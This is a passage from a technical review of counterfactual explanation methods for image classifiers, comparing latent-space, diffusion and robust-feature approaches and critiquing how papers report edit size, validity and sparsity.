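| Egyptian and Persian cat | 85% | 97% | 0.847 | 0.781 |

L1 gave closer images but failed more often, especially for the zebras and horses. Turning a zebra into a sorrel means recolouring the whole body, and some of the edits also added a stable-like background. An L1 penalty discourages such broad changes. However, the researchers set the two values of λ separately, by looking at pictures, so a stronger penalty rather than the norm itself may explain part of the gap.

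Neither norm was consistently better on faces. The L1 edits changed fewer facial attributes than the L2 edits on high-resolution portraits (1.56 versus 1.87 when the target was a smile) but slightly more on smaller ones (2.94 versus 2.77).

The repainting step had a clearer benefit. On the smaller portraits, it reduced the average number of changed attributes from 3.48 to 2.94 for smiles and from 3.76 to 2.94 for age, while over 99% of the edits stayed valid. However, when Jeanneret and colleagues passed the edited faces through a version of the filter with all its denoising steps, instead of the shortened version used in the search, only about 93% kept the target class. Some edits had therefore been fitted to the shortened filter, much as an adversarial example is fitted to one classifier.

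### Short steps between latent codes

A generator G turns a code z into an image G(z), so a search can change the code instead of the pixels. The distance between the old and new codes can then measure the size of the edit, but it depends on how the generator scales each number in the code. Suppose that moving the first number by 0.1 turns a head to the side, and moving the second by 1 slightly warms the colours. By code distance, the turned head is ten times nearer to the original than the warmer picture. Multiplying the first number by 100, and adjusting the generator to match, would reverse this order without changing any image. Grades and exam scores in the law-school data raised the same scaling problem, but here nobody knows what the individual numbers mean.

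A short step can also be adversarial, because the generator rules out most invisible patterns but not all. StyleGAN, a widely used family of generators, can describe an image with 512 numbers, so small changes to those numbers can change the image in at most 512 independent directions. In the linear example, the smallest edit had an L2 norm of 0.52. If the classifier's weights had the same norm but no particular relation to the generator's directions, the smallest edit the generator could produce would be about √(150,528/512) ≈ 17 times as large. Its L2 norm would be 8.9, which is still only about 6 grey levels per value.

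Goldwasser and Hooker's method encodes the image, moves the code in the direction that raises the target score, and stops when the score reaches a chosen value. It does not measure latent distance, and the edit stays small only because the search starts at the original and stops early. They recommend abandoning the search after many iterations, partly to exclude counterfactuals that are unrecognisably far from the original.

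On MNIST, the researchers used codes of 64 numbers and corrected a 6 that the classifier had read as a 0. The search gradually lengthened the stroke at the top left until the label changed. On photographs of celebrities, the classifier predicted whether the person was smiling. Three of the six printed edits are obvious and three are subtle. The researchers did not systematically compare their results with those of other methods.

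They also show three faces that the generator failed to reproduce accurately, changing the profile, the eyes or the hair before the search began. A viewer who compares the counterfactual with the photograph will mistake these errors for part of the explanation. The fair comparison is with the generator's own reconstruction of the photograph, but this helps only if the classifier gives the photograph and the reconstruction the same label.

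### Going past the classifier's boundary

A realistic image can still be a poor example of its new class. In *LeapFactual*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attribute this to a difference between the classifier's learned boundary and the true boundary between the classes. A latent search normally stops just after crossing the learned boundary. If the true boundary lies further on, the result may be a "6" that lacks the key features of a 6, even though every image along the way lies on the data manifold.

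Their method trains an additional flow model that moves codes gradually between random noise and the codes of a given class. Running the model backwards with the current label removes class information but keeps the rest, such as handwriting style, and running it forwards with the target label then adds information about the new class. The method repeats this round trip many times, each at a fraction of full strength, so that the old and new classes blend. Once the classifier predicts the target label, the backward and forward runs use the same label and cancel out, so the edit stops without a distance term.

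An optional second stage then makes the forward runs slightly stronger than the backward ones. This adds more of the target class after the label has changed, to move the image across the true boundary as well.

On a version of MNIST made for measuring the shapes of digits, the first stage reached the target class in 98.7% of cases, compared with 82.8% for an ordinary latent search. The second stage raised the success rate to 99.1%, but in Cao and colleagues' own results it also led to larger changes in all six measured properties. The average relative change in a digit's area, for example, rose from 0.17 to 0.23. They nevertheless write that the second stage did not compromise similarity.

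They also tested whether the edited images were good examples of their new classes. They trained a classifier on a fifth of a set of galaxy photographs, then retrained it with counterfactuals added under their target labels. Counterfactuals from the first stage lowered its accuracy from 81.1% to 79.7%, while those from both stages raised it to 82.4%. This is good evidence that edits that only just change the label often fail to produce a real member of the class. The result does not show that the larger edits explain the classifier better, since the extra features were by design not needed to change the classifier's answer.

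### Path length under robust features

Zaher and colleagues' method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG), searches in latent space but measures the edit by its effect on a robust network. It explains a plain classifier and uses the robust network only to measure distance. A *geodesic* is a shortest path, such as an aircraft's route over the curved surface of the earth.

The robust network is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet against edits with an L2 norm of up to 3. For a very small change to an image, the squared distance is

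Σₖ (1/Nₖ)·‖change in the responses of layer k‖₂²

where Nₖ is the number of responses in the layer. Dividing by Nₖ prevents large layers from dominating. The sum runs over five stages of the network, from early ones that respond to edges and textures to late ones that respond to whole objects. Like LPIPS, this distance compares a network's internal responses, but it comes from a robust network and needs no weights learned from human choices.

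For a larger change, PCG places a chain of codes z₀, z₁, … z_T between the original and the counterfactual, usually with T = 10, and generates an image from each. The *energy* of the path is the sum of the squared distances between neighbouring images, multiplied by T/2. Squaring favours even steps as well as short ones. If a single response rises from 0 to 1 in two steps, two steps of 0.5 give an energy of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while steps of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82.

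The optimisation has two phases:

1. Encode the original and any real image of the target class, and connect the two codes by a straight line. Keep both ends fixed and adjust the codes between them for 200 steps to lower the energy.
2. Release the far end and minimise the energy plus λ times the classification loss for another 300 steps. Start with λ = 0.0001 and multiply it by 5 every 50 steps. At the same intervals, find the point on the path that is closest to the original among those with the target label, make it the new end, and fill in the shortened path with new points.

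An elastic-net search starts at the original and moves outwards until the label changes. PCG starts from an image that already has the target label and moves back towards the original. The choice of starting image somewhat affects the result. With 15 starting images for each original, the average LPIPS distance between the resulting counterfactuals was 21% to 31% of the distance between random members of the target class.

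### What the pixel distances hid

The experiments covered three image collections: AFHQ (cats, dogs and wild animals), FFHQ (human faces) and PlantVillage (healthy and diseased leaves). Zaher and colleagues compared PCG with four other latent searches. REVISE penalises pixel distance. VSGD uses only the classification loss, much like Goldwasser and Hooker's method. RSGD also uses only that loss, but adjusts each step for how strongly the generator's pixels respond to it. RSGD-C adjusts for how strongly the classifier's features respond instead. The table gives the average distances from the original on AFHQ.

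| Method | Pixel L1 | Pixel L2 | Plain network's features | Robust network's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 1.20 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 2.70 |
| VSGD | 1.31 | 1.49 | 1.60 | 2.90 |
| RSGD | 0.85 | 1.32 | 0.70 | 1.85 |
| RSGD-C | 0.93 | 1.45 | 0.65 | 1.75 |
| PCG | 0.79 | 1.14 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

REVISE made the smallest edits by pixel L2, as it did on the faces and leaves, but by the robust distance its edits were almost nine times as large as PCG's. RSGD-C was fairly close to PCG by the plain network's features, but they differed clearly by the robust distance. A comparison with training images gave a similar result. In another robust network's features, REVISE's images were on average closer to animals of other classes than to animals of the target class, although the classifier gave 98% of them the target label.

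The printed REVISE results that Zaher and colleagues call adversarial examples seem to be visibly distorted pictures rather than edits that nobody can see. Their average LPIPS distance from the original was 0.85, compared with 0.24 for PCG.

Several features of the comparison favour PCG. The robust distance used for scoring resembles the one that PCG minimises, although the researchers say they computed it with a different network (their text names two different ones). The scoring distance also uses a formula for very small changes to measure whole edits. Only PCG starts from a real image of the target class, and no baseline simply returns the nearest such image. The other methods ran for the same 500 steps, apparently without stopping when the label changed, which could have carried VSGD far beyond the decision boundary. The study included no human judges.

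### Why a perceptual distance is not enough

The formula for Zaher and colleagues' metric implies that a pattern adds almost nothing to the distance if it hardly changes the robust network's features. Adversarial directions should therefore add little distance if robust training suppresses them. Zaher and colleagues write instead that the metric assigns large distances to these directions because robust training suppresses them.

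The same applies to any distance that agrees with human perception. An edit that nobody can see should have a perceptual distance near zero, so if it changes the classifier's output, it is the smallest counterfactual by that distance. A perceptual distance can stop a search from choosing a grey haze over a slightly moved line. To exclude invisible edits, the search also needs a limit on which images it can reach, or a classifier that does not respond to such edits.

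PCG's own results fit this argument. With λ fixed at 0.0001, so that the distance dominated, only 37% of the edits kept the target class. On a set of images for which every setting succeeded, this fixed λ gave an average LPIPS distance of 0.05, compared with 0.21 for the usual rising λ. But its images were less like real members of the target class. Their FID, computed with a robust network, was 14.9, compared with 9.5 for the rising λ. Much of the quality of PCG's images therefore probably comes from the generator and from starting with a real example, and not only from the distance.

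The robust features also limit what an explanation can show. If a plain classifier relies on a fine texture that the robust network ignores, PCG may still show a change in the ears or muzzle, because its path began at an animal with different ears. The edit would be valid but wouldn't reveal the texture. Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that the metric is least reliable for images unlike the robust network's training images. Medical scans would be an obvious example.

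### Regions and named concepts

A more direct approach is to limit what the edit may change. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* separates methods that restrict the allowed manipulations from those that use generative models to stay realistic. ACE belongs partly to both groups, since its mask confines the final edit to a region. ACE gets the mask from its search, but a user could draw one by hand to test whether editing the mouth alone can change the answer. Failing to find a valid edit inside the region is also informative, provided the search is good enough to find one if it exists.

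Identifying the region that changed doesn't show what changed there, so Goldwasser and Hooker describe their edits with named attributes such as lipstick, glasses or facial hair. They fit a simple linear model for each attribute to the codes of 10,000 labelled faces, then report how much each attribute's predicted probability differs between the original and the counterfactual. When an edit for an apparent-age classifier made one woman look older, the largest differences included less make-up.

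They suggest going further and projecting every step of the search onto the directions of the named attributes, so that the labels would describe the whole edit. "Small" could then mean that few attributes change. They have not tested this version, but one of their examples shows a likely problem. When the target was a change of perceived gender, the edit removed a person's hair below the ears, and none of the scores reflected it because the dataset has no label for hair length. A search confined to the named attributes would have no direction for hair length, but it might still shorten the hair through a related attribute such as wavy hair, and the report would then mislabel the change.

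### Does the edit describe the generator?

Every method in this section that uses a generative model may produce edits that reflect the model's training data more than the classifier. If most smiling people in that data wear make-up, the generator may add make-up along with a smile, whether or not the classifier responds to it. Jeanneret and colleagues observed a similar change when their filter altered people's hair, although only the smile mattered. They also consider the diffusion model's ability to capture dependencies between attributes a merit. This makes pictures coherent, but it can also lead the model to add features that the classifier ignores.

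ACE's mask restores the hair but cannot separate necessary from unnecessary changes inside the region where it keeps the edit. LeapFactual trains its flow model on the labels that the classifier assigns, which ties the flow model more closely to that classifier. But the flow model learns what images with a given label typically look like, not which of their features led to the label.

Zaher and colleagues explained two classifiers with different architectures and found that PCG changed the ears, muzzle and fur for both. They present this as evidence that the method works for any classifier. The same result would also be expected if the generator and metric produced much the same dog regardless of the classifier. Comparing edits for two classifiers known to rely on different features would be a better test.

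The most convincing reply is to check a finding without the generator. ACE's edits suggested that frowning made a classifier label young people as old. Jeanneret and colleagues photographed one person without and then with a frown, in the same setting, and the label changed from young to old. They also found that the smile classifier labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and that red make-up on the cheeks raised its confidence. These tests show that such features can affect classification in real photographs, but they included too few people to show how often.

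Some edits are also hard to attribute to the generator. For a classifier that predicts whether a car should drive on or slow down, ACE added the colours of traffic lights to buildings. Few street photographs show this, so a generator trained on them is unlikely to add those colours without the classifier's gradient.

### Choosing an approach

The approaches have different requirements and different definitions of a small edit. The times come from Zaher and colleagues, who used one high-end graphics processor and images of 512 by 512 pixels. Training each of their two generators took about 140 additional processor-hours.

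| Approach | Access needed | Cost | What "small" means | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion filter with a pixel penalty | Classifier's gradients; a diffusion model for similar images | About 500 denoising passes per image | Low L1 or L2 norm, plus a mask | L1 misses broad changes; the filter alters details inside the mask |
| Gradient steps in latent space | Classifier's gradients; a generator and a way to encode images | 1.6 minutes per image for VSGD | No measure; the search starts at the original and stops early | Poor reconstructions; faint or distorted edits |
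| Flow between classes | Classifier's labels only; a generator and encoder | Training a flow model for each classifier | The label has only just changed | The second stage adds features the classifier did not need |
| Path through robust features | Classifier's gradients; a generator, an encoder, a robust network and an image of the target class | 3.4 minutes per image | Short path in the robust network's features | Hides reliance on patterns the robust network ignores |
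| Named attributes | Classifier's gradients; a generator, an encoder and attribute labels | Fitting one linear model per attribute, plus the latent search | Few attributes change | The relevant attribute has no label |

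## Reporting and judging minimality

A method can shrink an edit by changing each pixel less, which improves proximity, or by changing fewer pixels, which improves sparsity. The elastic-net distance combines the two, so a reader can't tell from a lower value which one improved.

### How far and how many

Suppose an old method brightens ten pixels by 0.5 each. Three new methods all reduce the elastic-net distance from 3.0 to 1.2, with β = 0.1:

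| Edit | Pixels changed (L0) | L1 | Squared L2 | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old: 10 pixels by 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| New: 4 pixels by 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| New: 10 pixels by 0.3 | 10 | 3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| New: 125 pixels by 0.06 | 125 | 7.5 | 0.45 | 1.2 |

The four-pixel edit changes fewer pixels than the old method, each by as much as before. The second edit changes as many pixels as the old method, but by smaller amounts. The third changes a sixth of the pixels in a 28 by 28 scan, and its L1 norm is 1.5 times the old one. A paper that claims a "60% smaller edit" based on elastic-net distance could mean any of the three. The L1 norm alone can't distinguish sparser edits from weaker ones either, since it is 3 both for ten pixels changed by 0.3 and for six changed by 0.5.

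A reader would also seldom count changes in pixels. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) defines sparsity by the number of features an edit affects, and proximity by closeness to the original pixels. Recolouring someone's hair changes one feature but thousands of pixels, so the edit is sparse but not close to the original. Delzer and Bender, in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), want changes that are small but not too subtle, and ideally confined to a single concept. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Weighted Segmentation* (2025) counts the image regions that a method replaces, and reports a reduction from 3.5 to 3.0 regions on photographs of birds. Such counts are easier to interpret than a norm, but they depend on how someone separated the regions or concepts.

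### What a report must state

A reader can check a claim about edit size only if the report gives the following:

- The pixel range, such as 0–1 or 0–255.
- The resolution, the number of colour channels, and whether each distance is a sum or an average over the pixel values.
- The value of β, with the L1 and L2 terms listed separately.
- Whether L2 is squared, since papers that use the name "elastic net" differ on this.
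- The validity rate, the number of images attempted, and how the target class was chosen.
- Whether the averages cover only valid counterfactuals or all attempts, and what distance a failed search receives.
- The number of attempts per image and the rule for picking one of them.

A report should give the average squared L2 norm, because readers cannot calculate the average elastic-net distance from the average L2 norm. For example, two edits with L2 norms of 1 and 3 have an average norm of 2, whose square is 4, but the average of their squares is 5.

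### Closer only because the hard images failed

Suppose two methods attempt the same 100 images, 60 easy and 40 hard. Method A finds a valid counterfactual for every image, at a distance of 2 for the easy images and 8 for the hard ones. Method B finds one only for the easy images, at a distance of 2.5.

| Summary | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Validity rate | 100% | 60% |
| Average distance, valid images only | 4.4 | 2.5 |
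| Average distance, all images, failures counted as 0 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| Average distance, the 60 images both solved | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Median distance, failures counted as infinitely far | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Valid and closer than 3 | 60% | 60% |
| Valid and closer than 10 | 100% | 60% |

Method B is worse on every image, yet its average distance over valid images is 43% lower. If a failed search returns the unchanged original, its distance is zero, so averaging over all images makes the error larger.

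Comparing only the images that both methods solved gives the right order here, but it leaves out B's 40 failures. The shared set also depends on which methods are compared. Adding a third method that solves only the ten easiest images would reduce the comparison to those ten. The median avoids both problems as long as each method solves more than half the images.

### Success within a distance limit

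*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* combines validity and proximity in one criterion. For an original x, an edited image x′ and a limit t,

success(x, x′, t) = 1 if the class changes and d(x, x′) < t, and 0 otherwise

The success rate is the average over all tested images, so a failed search counts as a failure at every limit. Plotting the rate against t shows what fraction of images a method can change at each distance. The paper draws these curves for L1, L2, LPIPS and 1 − SSIM, on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that the classifiers had labelled healthy.

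The paper's method, which borrows pixel values from a scan with a positive diagnosis, did best at short distances. On the brain scans, its stronger version succeeded for 85% of images within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and for the same percentage within a 1 − SSIM distance of 0.2. On the skin lesions, it reached 67% at an LPIPS limit of 0.48 and a 1 − SSIM limit of 0.21. At larger limits on the skin lesions, two generative methods and a simple patching method overtook it, mostly by altering much of the picture. A success rate reported at only one limit could therefore favor either the paper's method or its competitors.

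The choice of distance also mattered. One of the generative methods changed the label of most brain scans but had a success rate of zero under L1 and L2 at every limit shown. A brightness shift across the whole scan or a mismatch in pixel scale could produce such large pixel distances.

The largest limit on each curve is the 99th percentile of the distances between pairs of images in the dataset, so a method that returned an unrelated patient's diseased scan would usually fall within it. The right-hand end of the curve therefore measures little besides validity, and evidence of minimal change has to come from the left-hand end, where the limits are smaller.

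The paper also compares the edited images with one another, using only the originals for which every method succeeded. One generative method's results resembled each other far more than the originals did. This check is useful because a method that turns every patient's scan into much the same picture is not explaining individual decisions.

### Flips that a second classifier confirms

A distance limit does not exclude adversarial edits, which are both valid and close to the original image. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue that the field has focused too much on minimality. If a face is already on the border between "smiling" and "serious", faint changes to unrelated pixels are enough to change the label. They would prefer one decisive change to the mouth, so they favor sparsity in meaningful features over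 a small distance.

They train a second classifier to imitate the first, from a different random start, and calculate two rates:

flip rate = images whose label changed / images attempted

non-adversarial rate = flips that the second classifier also shows / all flips

One sparsity score uses a list Δ of changes in meaningful features, such as 40 facial attributes. It is 1 minus the ratio of the average absolute change, excluding the largest, to the largest absolute change. Another score, gain, is the share of a classifier's errors that disappears after retraining using the counterfactuals.

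One of their datasets, Square, shows a small square on a plain background. The classifier should judge the brightness of the square but has learned to rely on the background. The table gives the results in percent. The fourth column is the product of the two rates, which is the share of all attempts that produced a confirmed flip.

| Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Confirmed flips | Sparsity | Gain |
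|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.4 | 100.0 | 3.4 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| DiME | 31.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 | 92.0 | 9.3 |
| FastDiME | 24.0 | 36.7 | 8.8 | 87.9 | −3.3 |
| SCE | 100.0 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 93.4 |

All four methods use diffusion models, and SCE is the paper's own. ACE, the diffusion filter described earlier, has the best sparsity and the best non-adversarial rate in the table, although it failed on more than 96% of the images. This is the same effect as in the worked example, with sparsity in place of distance. The paper's claim that SCE had the best non-adversarial rate on five of six tests is true only when excluding ACE's result on Square. That exclusion is reasonable, and elsewhere the paper also excludes a variant that flipped 2% of images and scored 100 on sparsity, but readers need the flip rates to see why.

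Methods can also rank in the opposite order when only confirmed flips are counted. On faces with an added copyright tag, DiME changed 88.5% of the labels and ACE changed 34.0%. Multiplying these rates by each method's non-adversarial rate gives 11% for DiME and 19% for ACE.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, report the confirmed share directly as the *non-adversarial flip rate*:

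NAFR = images to which both classifiers give the target class / images attempted

The denominator includes every image, so a method cannot raise this score by failing on the hard ones. An adversarial pattern that transfers to the second classifier can still raise it, which is a real danger when one network was trained to imitate the other. According to the 2026 paper, SCE's high rate on faces came partly from painted masks and textures that do not look like parts of a face.

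### Sparsity in an independent encoder

The 2026 paper measures sparsity with the Hoyer formula, which Duhme and colleagues applied to pixels. Here it applies to the change Δ in the output of a separate encoder, a network that describes each image by d interpretable numbers:

sparsity = (√d − ‖Δ‖₁/‖Δ‖₂) / (√d − 1)

As with pixels, a higher score means a sparser edit. In these experiments d is 2. For hair colour, the encoder measures how blond and how male a face appears. If an edit changes blondness by 1 and maleness by 0.2, then ‖Δ‖₁ = 1.2, ‖Δ‖₂ ≈ 1.02, and the sparsity is about 0.57. The 2025 formula gives the same edit a score of 1 − 0.2/1 = 0.8, so sparsity scores from the two papers are not comparable. Doubling both changes affects neither score, so neither measures proximity.

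The table shows results for four of the six methods tested, again in percent. DiDAE is the paper's own method and changes one feature direction at a time. The tissue samples are patches to be classified as tumour or healthy.

| Method | Hair: NAFR | Hair: sparsity | Hair: gain | Tissue: NAFR | Tissue: sparsity | Tissue: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 19.5 | 47.4 | 16.0 | 49.5 | 47.6 | −3.9 |
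| FastDiME | 8.4 | 35.3 | 13.1 | 34.6 | 38.4 | 15.3 |
| SCE | 96.5 | 29.5 | 23.4 | 43.0 | 16.3 | 22.2 |
| DiDAE | 58.9 | 61.1 | 35.5 | 58.3 | 31.5 | 35.0 |

On hair colour, SCE does best on confirmed flips and DiDAE makes the sparsest edits. On tissue, DiME made the sparsest edits of the six methods, but retraining the classifier with those edits made it slightly worse. The results for DiME and SCE come from a single run each, so small differences are weak evidence.

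In the 2026 paper, Bender and colleagues give gain the most weight because it depends on accuracy on real images, and retraining on adversarial patterns doesn't help a classifier there. They concede that gain is coarse and depends on who or what labels the counterfactuals before retraining. They also note that their face encoder learned from the same labels as DiDAE, which favours DiDAE on sparsity.

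The 2026 paper leaves out L1, L2 and LPIPS because proximity rewards many faint changes spread over the image. That objection is sound, but without any distance measure, a method could score well by replacing a blond woman with a different, dark-haired woman. Both classifiers would assign the new label, and the edit would look almost perfectly sparse to an encoder that measures only blondness and maleness. The paper notes that returning a typical member of the target class gives a perfect non-adversarial flip rate. An upper limit on distance is therefore still useful, even if a search should not minimize distance.

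### Do people make the smallest edit?

All these measures depend on someone knowing what a good edit looks like. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked people to make the edits themselves. They selected 50 MNIST digits that a network had misclassified. Forty-two computer science students saw each digit with its wrong and correct labels, and used an on-screen pen and eraser to help the program classify it correctly. Half of the students were also told to make the smallest possible changes.

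The researchers gave the same digits to four methods: Wachter's search with an L1 penalty, the pertinent negatives of Dhurandhar and colleagues, Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype-guided search, and the latent search REVISE. People's edits were significantly larger than those of the first three methods by both L1 and L2 (p < 0.001). REVISE's edits were larger than people's by L1 but not reliably different by L2. The instruction to edit minimally made people's edits smaller, but still larger than those of the first three methods.

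The larger edits also moved the digits further into the correct class. The network's average confidence, measured while randomly switching off some of its units, was 0.94 for people's edits and between 0.59 and 0.66 for the three methods with small edits. In a pilot with five people and 30 quick sketches, participants added rotor blades to a helicopter that the network had misclassified as a mushroom, while the methods changed a few pixels almost invisibly. REVISE found no counterfactual for many of the sketches, and its average distance covers only the successes, which Delaney and colleagues acknowledge makes it look better.

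The researchers averaged all the edited versions of each digit to obtain one human answer, which affects the L2 comparison. If half the participants fully brighten one pixel and half fully brighten its neighbour, the average changes both pixels by 0.5. The L1 norm is still 1, but the L2 norm falls from 1 to 0.71. Averaging therefore tends to understate people's L2 distances. The result for the three methods still holds, but the apparent tie with REVISE may not.

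The study shows that people do not naturally edit the way a norm-minimising search does. It is weaker evidence that they *prefer* larger edits, since nobody compared finished explanations. A pen cannot easily make faint changes across a whole scan. The participants also had no live prediction to check when the label had changed, so even those who tried to edit minimally had good reason to draw more than necessary. And the task of "helping the program" is closer to correcting a digit than to explaining a decision.

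Results from other user studies are mixed. According to Delaney and colleagues' survey, Förster and colleagues found that participants rated a rival method's counterfactuals as more typical, realistic and suitable than those from Wachter's search. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer report in their title that participants learned better from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones, although only in an abstract setting. The survey adds that Kuhl's participants apparently could not tell the two kinds apart. The edits people like, the edits they would draw and the edits that help them learn may therefore differ in size.

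A later study, *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), showed 24 participants mock-up explanations of bird classifications, including counterfactuals. It examined the effect of making explanations interactive, not the size of the edit. The 2026 papers on medical images and on DiDAE leave tests with people to future work.

### Accepting or rejecting a counterfactual

The checks below start with the cheapest. The first four concern the claim of minimality, and the rest concern what the edit can explain.

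1. Classify the final image file, after any rounding, resizing or smoothing. Reject the counterfactual if it does not receive the target class. The medical method described above smooths the image after its search has confirmed the new label, so the label needs another check.
2. Look for the pixel range, the resolution, β and the exact formula. If any of them is missing, disregard the reported distance or recompute it from the images.
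3. Find the validity rate. If methods differ in it, reject any ranking based on averages over valid images, and ask for success rates at several distance limits.
4. Try to make the edit smaller. Weaken all of it by a tenth, then restore the original pixels one connected patch at a time. If the target class survives either change, the edit is not minimal.
5. Test the image on a separately trained classifier. If the new label disappears, the edit may still expose a weakness of the first network, but reject it as an explanation of what distinguishes the two classes.
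6. Show the original and the counterfactual to someone who does not know the labels, and ask what changed. For a patient or a loan applicant, reject an edit that nobody can describe. For an engineer auditing the network, keep it and record it as a weakness.
7. Count the separate things that person names. If there are several, undo each in turn where possible, and keep only those without which the label changes back.
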